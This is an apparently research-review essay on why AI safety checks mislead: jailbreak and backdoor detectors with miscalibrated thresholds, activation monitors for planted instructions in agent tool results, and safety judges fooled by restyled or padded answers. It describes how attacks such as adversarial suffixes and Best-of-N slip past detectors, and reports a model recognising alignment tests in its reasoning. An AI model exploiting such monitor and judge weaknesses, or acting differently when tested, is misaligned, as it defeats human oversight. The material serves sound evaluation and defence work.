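In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, and for a simpler one based on perplexity. They ran each detector on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested it against twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed into a chatbot. The table shows the percentage of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

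| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most of the measured rates are higher. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower false-positive rate than calibrating it on Dolly, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the cause either.

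For MTK and the linear probe, part of the problem is that both had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. New Dolly prompts therefore got low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

### High AUROC and few detections

Calibrating on ToxicChat instead lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, its average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate had depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

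The loss varied widely. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, an attack that adds a specially constructed suffix to a request, but detected only 0.2% of these attacks. On Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.902 for requests in Zulu but detected only 3.4% of them.

These numbers are compatible because AUROC counts how many harmless prompts an attack outscores, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring harmless prompts. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts misses every attack. In general,

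highest AUROC with no detections = 1 − false-positive rate

A safety check can have an AUROC as high as 0.95 and still catch nothing at a threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate, or as high as 0.99 if the threshold gives a 1% rate.

SAA on Llama 2 comes close to this extreme. MTK's AUROC was 0.942, and it detected 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% but all of them at 7.6%. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, MTK would have detected about 72% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate with the same AUROC.

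The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also combined the attack with 850 different requests. MTK detected 0.7% of these on Llama 3, compared with 96.9% of the same requests without the suffix, so the suffix evidently prevented detection.

At a 1% threshold, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve families on any model, although average AUROC reached 0.962. At the same threshold, the perplexity detector caught every SAA attack on three of the models but averaged 9% to 17% across all the families. It could complement another detector, but running both would also combine their false alarms.

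The attackers in this study did not adapt to the detectors, so detection rates may be lower against attackers who do. However, a missed attack prompt doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Of 40 checked answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Reference examples

Some detectors also need examples to compute their scores in the first place. MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it finds the k nearest harmless references and counts how many malicious references are closer to the prompt than each of them. If m_j is the count for the j-th nearest harmless reference, then

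rank feature = (k + 1)/2 + (m_1 + ... + m_k)/k

With k = 3 and no malicious references nearby, the feature is 2. With counts of 1, 4 and 7, it is 6. MTK then flags prompts whose values across the layers are unlike those of harmless prompts. It therefore detects unusual patterns, which are not always malicious, and the pattern depends on its references. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references nearby than ordinary harmless prompts did.

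To test the effect of the references, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with SAA-style prompts, recalibrated the threshold, and used different prompts for testing. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected, averaged over three sets of references.

| Model | SAA before | SAA after | Other eleven families before | Other eleven families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
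| Llama 2 | 4.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 100 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 100 | 56.3 | 49.2 |

The new references closed the gap on three models, with modestly worse results on the other families, but made all results worse on Mistral. Replacing the same references with ordinary malicious prompts never improved SAA detection, so the gains came from the SAA-style examples rather than from the replacement itself.

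Even a random choice of references can change the results. When the researchers redrew only the reference set for Mistral, detection of the same SAA prompts ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK with 50 random seeds, and the seeds in its published configuration ranked first or second by average AUROC on all four models. Nobody knows why those seeds were chosen, but typical seeds would give somewhat worse results.

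### One threshold on several sources

When an alarm threshold is calibrated on a mix of sources, the overall false-alarm rate can stay close to its target while the rates for individual sources differ widely. Alfano and colleagues calibrated Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions pooled from all their sources. It flagged 5.4% of new harmless sessions overall, but 2.5% of those from the red-teaming campaign, 6.9% of those from deployment, and 9.6% and 19.3% of those from two vendors. The 19.3% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points.

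The same threshold flagged only 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Programmers therefore get few false alarms, but a lower threshold on this traffic could catch more misuse without exceeding the 5% limit.

*SpecGuard* detects backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) by measuring a kind of agreement that a trigger lowers. This agreement is also normally lower on open-ended summaries than on structured tasks, so a threshold set on mathematics problems could flag many harmless summaries. *SpecGuard* (2026) argues that such a shift invalidates the threshold but not the detection signal, and recommends calibrating on representative traffic from the deployment.

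Recalibration works best when harmless and harmful scores remain far apart. The summaries' scores were also closer to the triggered ones, so restoring the false-positive rate there would mean missing more triggers. Recalibration also requires real prompts that someone has confirmed to be harmless, because the high scores of any attacks left in the calibration set push the threshold up.

### The 59-case minimum

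A threshold calibrated on the right kind of traffic is still an estimate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each in the usual way, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%.

A developer who wants 95% confidence has to choose a higher threshold. The most cautious choice from n calibration cases is the highest score among them. This is still too low if all n cases miss the top 5% of harmless scores. Each case misses that range with probability 0.95, so n independent cases all miss it with probability 0.95^n. This probability first drops below 5% at 59 cases, the same number of answers a tester needs to catch a 5% failure rate, so with fewer cases even the highest score doesn't give 95% confidence.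 A 10% false-alarm rate requires 29 cases, and a 1% rate requires 299.

With exactly 59 cases, the threshold must be the highest score, which may be too high to catch many attacks. More cases allow a lower threshold. If b calibration cases score above it, the true rate exceeds 5% only if at most b of the n cases fell in the top 5%:

chance that the true rate exceeds 5% = sum over j from 0 to b of C(n, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(n−j)

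Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With 100 cases, b can be at most 1, compared with 5 under the usual method. With 200 cases, the limits are 4 and 10.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of guarantee with a weaker one, which keeps the false-positive rate below 5% on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. By the paper's formula, 19 cases can be enough for the weaker guarantee. But if the developer sets the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores, there is a 38% chance that its true false-positive rate exceeds 5%.

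Both guarantees assume that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the deployment traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows that a threshold can perform very badly when the wording changes. Xiao tested a detector that checks whether a reply closely resembles a stored message, in order to catch malicious instructions spreading between email agents. For each of two models, none of the 192 legitimate calibration replies scored above the recalibrated threshold. If the cases were independent, this would support a claim that the true false-alarm rate is below about 1.5%.

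When requests used new wording, the detector flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies (8%) for one model and 69 of 192 (36%) for the other. Most of its false alarms at the default threshold were replies to users who had asked for a quotation or for a template to be reused. For the first model, recalibration also cut the number of spreading instructions detected from 11 of 19 to 1.

The 192 calibration replies were not really independent, because they came from 24 request templates with eight stored messages each. Counting them as 24 independent cases raises the upper limit from 1.5% to about 12%. The 8% is within that limit, but the 36% is far above it, so the new wording probably changed the scores as well.

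### Alarms per step and per task

Developers may calibrate a detector on single steps, but a false alarm usually interrupts the whole task, and the chance of one grows with the number of steps. If the false alarm rate is 5% per step, a harmless task with ten independent steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^10), and one with 20 steps has a 64% chance. To keep the chance at 5% for a ten-step task, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

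The steps of a task are rarely independent. A developer can avoid modeling this dependence by taking the highest score in each harmless task and calibrating on those maxima. Schirmer and colleagues likewise count one false alarm if any step of a harmless sequence crosses the threshold. With this method, the 59 cases must be 59 tasks, however many steps each contains.

Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in harmless sessions but 5.44% of the sessions themselves. The test sessions contained about 19 scored chunks on average. If false alarms had occurred independently across chunks, the probe would have flagged about 14% of sessions, so false alarms probably tended to occur together in the same sessions.

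Even a 5% false-positive rate may be far too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic safeguard refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves misuse, and a detector catches 95% of misuse while flagging 5% of harmless sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. If a change in traffic raises the false-positive rate to 20%, it raises 19,980 false alarms.

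### From a good probe to a valid alarm

Gao examined what happens when a developer fixes the threshold of a high-AUROC monitor before testing. In the main experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing a planted instruction. The monitors used the model's activations at its next request to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case.

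One monitor, which averaged the activations over the request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. Of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once, it detected none at its 5% threshold and four at its 10% threshold. These counts aren't directly comparable with the AUROC, because they are per case rather than per attempt.

Two other monitors had the opposite problem. One used activations at the last token of the request, and the other combined those activations with information from the visible text. At thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, they raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the 75 cases with a safe attempt. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the first monitor would have had about a 0.2% chance of a false alarm rate that high. At these thresholds, both monitors detected more than half of the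 unsafe cases, but with about twice the intended false alarm rate.

Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases, and therefore treats the 38 as too few for a firm conclusion. The monitors did better on two other tasks. At their 5% thresholds, monitors that combined activations with text detected 64% of high-stakes requests and predicted 72% of model refusals, more than text-based monitors did.

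Gao proposes an eight-field "contract" that specifies what a monitor's result applies to. The last column lists the field values for the planted-instruction experiment.

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at the same moment | The visible history up to the tool result |
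| Identity | Which cases count as the same and must not be in both training and test data | Cases from the same user task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | At the next request, before the action |
| Unit | What an alarm counts against | One case with ten attempts |
| Comparator | The alternative the monitor has to beat | Text features and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | The cases and rule that set the threshold | 100 separate harmless cases, with 95% confidence |
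| Cost | Computing, review and interruptions | Partly measured, with no figures for human review |

Changing one part of the measurement setup can change the result considerably. At the 5% threshold, the text-based monitor detected 36% of 14 unsafe cases when each case had one attempt, and 5% of 38 when each had ten. These samples are small, but the difference is a reason not to apply a result for retried tasks to an agent that tries once.

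The contract also limits which claims the evidence can support. The weakest claim, "representation accessibility", requires only that a probe can rank new cases using the activations. "Restricted predictive value" requires the probe to outperform a competitive alternative that has the same information. "Alarm-policy validity" requires a threshold fixed on independent cases, error rates measured on enough test cases, checks for changes in traffic and a statement of costs. Two of Gao's four experiments reached the first level, two reached the second and none reached the third.

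Under Gao's rule, the monitor abstains if the calibration set is too small, meaning its threshold is infinite and it never raises an alarm. This happened in a test of web agents, which had only 23 independent harmless cases when even a 10% threshold needs 29. The monitor's false-positive rate was zero, but Gao doesn't count that as a success. An abstaining monitor also catches no attacks, so the system needs some other protection.

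A monitor can also raise no alerts because its scores are too coarse, even when there are plenty of cases. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that assign agents to a limited number of risk levels. With a 10% cap on false alarms, 25 of 48 test runs raised no alerts. Successful tasks had reached the highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the cap.

A threshold can still fail even when all eight fields are filled in. The confidence calculation covers false alarms but not missed attacks, and it applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the calibration data. A different mix of customers, an attacker who adapts, or an update to the model can invalidate it.

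The guarantee also holds only on average, so some groups of users may get many more false alarms than others. At its 5% threshold, the text-based monitor in the planted-instruction experiment flagged 2.7% of all cases with a safe attempt, but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. Calibrating the threshold separately for each group would address this, but it would require at least 59 independent harmless cases per group.

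## AI judges validated on one style of answer

A judge that labels answers safe or unsafe is also a kind of detector. Many of the failure rates in the earlier sections came from judges, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. Developers usually justify a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a few hundred answers. That agreement is also measured under specific test conditions, including which models wrote the answers, which attacks produced them and what style they were written in.

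Raw agreement with humans can also overstate how well a judge works. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, the judge Llama Guard agreed with humans on 77% to 79% of the answers from four models, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. If humans call 78% of answers harmful, a judge that flags everything agrees with them 78% of the time and has a kappa of 0. On a fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 93% and kappa was 0.83. A developer who validated the judge only on Llama 3.1 8B's answers would have greatly overestimated its reliability on the other four models.

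### Harmful answers rewritten as stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether four open judges would label an answer the same way when only its style changed. They took 100 answers, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, a formal news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting rarely changed whether an answer was harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each judge labelled safe.

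| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

With 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two percentage points. On stories, the HarmBench judge missed 18 answers instead of 6, and ShieldGemma missed 35 instead of 25. WildGuard's miss rate rose by 12 points according to the paper's text but by 10 according to its table. A 10-point rise is five answers, which could be chance. Bullet points improved the accuracy of all four judges by one or two answers in 100.

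The three judges that missed more harmful stories also flagged fewer harmless ones. For example, the HarmBench judge's false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. These judges seem to have become more lenient towards stories in general, much as a change in traffic can shift all of a detector's scores relative to a fixed threshold. LLaMA Guard became stricter, and its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

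Deliberate changes to the answers caused more errors. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless answer after each original one, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the originals, labelled every answer safe. With the longest additions, the HarmBench judge labelled 94% of harmful answers safe.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that all 11 models it tested as safety judges were highly susceptible to simple features of an answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, reports that an apology at the start of an answer was enough to shift their preferences by up to 98%.

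### From judge errors to a reported failure rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula for the effect of a judge's errors. For a failure rate, it is

reported rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the judge never flags a harmless one. If the judge's false-negative rate is 10%, the reported failure rate is 9%. If the false-negative rate rises to 34%, an increase as large as the HarmBench judge showed on stories, the reported failure rate drops to 6.6%. The model appears to fail about a quarter less often, although it gives harmful answers just as often as before.

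When failures are rare, false alarms usually matter more, because most answers are harmless. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the two reported rates would be 13.5% and 11.1%, both too high. If the true rate were only 1%, the better judge's reported rate would be 5.9%, and most of the reported failures would be false alarms.

The HarmBench judge made both kinds of error. At its measured error rates, a model that fails 10% of the time would have a reported failure rate of 28.6% if it wrote in the original style and 19.0% if it wrote stories. A comparison of two such models would wrongly show the one that writes stories to be a third safer.

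Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The error rates have to come from human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 labelled answers. Even that interval is wide for a failure rate of 10%.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the tested ones. Correcting the 19.0% figure for stories with the HarmBench judge's error rates on the original answers would give −4.5%. Too few labels can also produce a negative rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset were below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels.

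*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ too much between the models it grades to use the same rates for both. The correction for these errors divides by a number that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, this number was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models can reverse a comparison, and Fiedler found a case where the corrected result confidently favoured the worse model. Having people label answers from each model separately avoids this but multiplies their work.

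### Judges on jailbroken answers

Eiras and colleagues changed the style of answers on purpose, but it changes in red-teaming anyway, because attacks can distort a model's answers and different models write differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined changes in the attack, the model under attack and the type of harm. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, both as plain requests and with four kinds of jailbreak. Human annotators rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

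The researchers then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correctly and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's answers, depending on the attack. Accuracy also varied by type of harm and by individual request.

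Judges would probably do better on an ordinary set of test answers. To save labour, the annotators rated only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and kept harmless answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The study therefore can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. Its evidence is mainly about false alarms, which inflate failure rates. By its counts, only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped.

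False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One such attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 small random changes to the text of each request, and testers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any answer. With that many attempts, even a judge that rarely flags harmless answers will probably flag at least one of them. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that humans had confirmed as harmful.

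The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting that request as a success. They also offer a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. That is still low, and a benchmark limited to harms that judges recognise easily provides no evidence about other harms.

### Default settings in the judge's software

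The judge's sampling settings are also test conditions, and software may leave them at values nobody chose. In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released its test software, aisev, for free public use. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev called its judge without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on the same borderline answer disagreed up to about half the time, so a model could pass one run and fail the next with the same text.

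Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more stable but not fully repeatable. Of seven items close to the pass mark, one or two still had verdicts that changed even when Tamba forced the judge to take the top-scoring token at every step. This result doesn't show how often verdicts on typical answers change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a wider set of 29 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

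A tester can't always choose a low temperature. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic homework grading, required a temperature of at least 1. When GPT-5 mini graded the same work five times, one student's total varied by 6.5 points.

Testers who run a model on their own servers can also use a mode that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), restarting the server changed 1.38% of graded outcomes because the model's answers changed, and this mode removed those differences completely. The same mode could make an open-weight judge repeatable, but customers of a commercial model can't switch it on themselves.

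An AI judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that temperature had a large effect on how consistently models scored essays but almost none on how harshly they scored on average. Averaging a judge's repeated scores makes the result more precise, but it may still be too high or too low.

Another hidden default is to count an answer as safe when the call to the judge fails. A script for repeated judging in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) did this and did not save the number of errors. If 5% of calls failed at random, a 10% rate of unsafe answers would be reported as 9.5%. The effect would be larger if calls containing harmful text failed more often. That is plausible with commercial judges, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting such text often led to suspended accounts.

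### The wording of the policy and the Judge Card

Many judges also receive a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether verdicts depend on how that policy is worded. They had each judge read a policy and records of agents' actions, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. They first published the test in May 2026 and later added a more powerful judge, GPT-5.6 Sol.

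The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms and moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, strictness and three other features. Because verdicts also change when nothing in the prompt does, the main measure subtracts that background rate:

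excess changes = verdicts changed by a rewrite − verdicts changed by repeating the same prompt

The table gives percentages of verdicts, all at temperature 0. The last column shows the effect of deliberately replacing a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Excess, all three rewrites | Excess, exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
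| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as any rewrite, almost always from unsafe to safe. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. The lenient policy's large effect is a reason to publish the policy along with the score. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a low failure rate reflects the agent's behaviour or a lenient definition of failure.

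The rewrites still changed some verdicts on clear cases. In one, an agent had republished material from a public health website, and humans had labeled this safe under both the strict and the lenient standard. DeepSeek also judged it safe every time under the original policy, but judged the same actions unsafe when "is prohibited from" replaced "must not".

Weng and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a "Judge Card" for each judge. It records:

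- the judge's version and the date of the test
- the policy and the test cases
- the temperature, the output format and the rule for reading and retrying answers
- how often verdicts changed on repetition, after rewrites and under the lenient policy
- how many verdicts the software could not read

Gemini 3 Flash's excess changes were 7.6% excluding unreadable verdicts, but 26.6% if each one counted as a change.

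The card also combines the results into a score from 0 to 1, which is less useful than the separate entries. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54, or "fragile", even though rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than repetition did. Its whole penalty comes from the 31% of its changed verdicts that occurred on clear cases after harmless rewrites, which may be ordinary randomness. The results also depend on the policy. With a second policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the smallest excess among the four original judges to the largest, at 6.1%.

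A completed card would have exposed the missing temperature in aisev, but not the HarmBench judge's trouble with stories, because the card has no entry for the style of the answers or for error rates against human labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that could help fill this gap. The software edits the answers instead of the policy, sometimes preserving their meaning and sometimes changing it, and checks whether the judge's verdict stays the same or changes accordingly. The paper's conference version reports that none of the four judges tested was reliable across all four benchmarks.

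### Scoring by code, several judges and human audits

Testers can avoid using a judge when the harm is an action that a program can check, such as a forbidden tool call. This scoring is completely repeatable. In *Exact on Paper*, rescoring 10,140 outputs by code changed none of the results. The main drawback is that someone has to write and check rules for every tool and every kind of forbidden action, and an error in a rule recurs every time the rule is applied. Code can't decide whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous, and Gringras found that keyword searches are a poor substitute for a judge.

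The cost of judging rises roughly in proportion to the number of judges. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, voting doesn't help. AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists using several judges as a possible way to reduce bias and randomness.

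Voting among judges would probably help with some errors more than others. Weng and colleagues found that rewrites changed different judges' verdicts on mostly different cases, so a majority vote should remove many of those changes. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. Three of the four judges were each right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. The selection of answers may exaggerate this, because harmless answers that have fooled one judge are likely to fool others.

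Human labels are the most direct check on a judge, especially if the sample covers every condition that the test compares. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had an annotator label 250 answers from four versions of an attack, with extra answers near the judge's threshold. The annotator agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have changed the attack success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points but not the paper's main rankings, so the judge was accurate enough for that comparison.

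Audits need more labels than one might expect. If 10% of a model's answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 harmful ones. If the judge misses two of those, its false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and a separate estimate for stories would need another sample. Labelling only the answers the judge flags takes less work but doesn't reveal the harmful ones it missed. Oversampling doubtful answers helps if the calculation then weights each group by its share of all answers.

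People are also too slow to replace a judge that has to block an answer while the user waits. For some harms, ordinary annotators can't supply the right label, because it takes a specialist to tell whether instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack would work. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had tried to comply, and an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

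## Recording the conditions of a safety check

A company may read that a model refused 99% of harmful requests in a test. It can judge whether that result applies to its own product only if the testers recorded their conditions in enough detail to compare them with the product's.

To produce a result, a tester chooses a model, gives it instructions and questions, connects it to any tools, draws answers, stops it at some limit, scores the answers and draws a conclusion. These steps determine what belongs in the record:

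- the exact model version, because developers sometimes change a model without changing its name
- the full system prompt, because a few sentences about authorisation and privacy can greatly reduce forbidden tool calls
- the questions and the answer format
- the tools, and whether they were real or simulated
- the harness, including memory, retries and any compaction
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature
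- the number of answers per prompt
- the budget in tokens, turns, time or money
- the scorer, including a judge's version, temperature and written policy
- the calibration data, meaning the cases behind an alarm threshold or the validation of a judge
- the date, because an argument about what attackers can afford weakens as prices fall
- the claim that the testers wanted to support

Gao's eight-field contract covers some of these items in more depth for alarms, and Judge Cards do so for judges.

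A record of a safety check needs to include what the testers observed as well as the settings they used, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 tasks in a context where high scores might lead developers to remove abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. None of the comparison samples showed such signs.

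### Five reporting formats

Several groups have proposed standard formats for such records. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviews 68 papers on reporting problems and presents a short summary card for each model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) provides a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, written in consultation with 23 experts.

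The other two research formats are meant for large collections of results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines a machine-readable record for each test run and has a public database of these records. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026) takes its run data from that database, adds information about the benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. OpenAI's list from May 2026 is a set of headings for reports by outside testers.

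The table shows where each format covers the twelve items. A dash means that the format's main description doesn't list the item.

| Item | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | Every Eval Ever | STREAM | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model name | Yes | Yes, with provider or software | Exact version | Yes |
| System prompt | Prompting method | Prompt template | Optional full prompts | Under elicitation | Under harness |
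| Questions and format | Benchmark name | Benchmark and subset | Benchmark, optional questions | Number, type and an example | Yes |
| Tools | – | – | For agents | Under elicitation | Yes |
| Harness | Optional link to code | For agents | Yes | Under elicitation | Yes |
| Sampling settings | – | Yes | Yes | Under elicitation | Reasoning setting |
| Answers per prompt | – | – | Yes | Number of runs | Attempts and retries |
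| Budget | – | Token limit, other limits for agents | Token limit | Under elicitation | Turns, tokens, time and cost |
| Scorer | Metric | Metric and judge settings | Metric | Grader and process | For comparisons |
| Calibration data | – | – | – | Check of the grader | – |
| Date | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Claim | Ability tested | Benchmark's purpose | – | Capability, threat and decisive results | Yes |

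STREAM's single elicitation criterion covers five of the items, so a developer could satisfy it with a paragraph that describes the harness well but omits the temperature. Every Eval Ever has separate fields, so a missing temperature is easy to spot. But it has no field for the claim, so a reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether the testers wanted to compare two models or rule out a danger.

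None of the five formats has an item for how the testers set an alarm threshold. The formats were designed mainly for benchmarks, where the score is the result. A developer could fill in any of the five for a misuse detector without revealing that all the calibration prompts were short.

### How often published results omit their conditions

Ghosh and colleagues collected 101,955 published results and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked only for the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, they also looked for the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the token limit from 95.6%, so at least 93% lacked both. No agent result included the test plan or the limits on the run.

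The database had results from both the developer and an independent tester for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those pairs, the independent testers' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

These percentages cover only what reached the database. Many results came from leaderboards, and a setting that testers published only in a paper's appendix may never have been copied across. Missing data is a bigger problem for the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of 28 documentation items, the equivalent of three. Much of this documentation comes from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the low median may reflect missing cards more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators.

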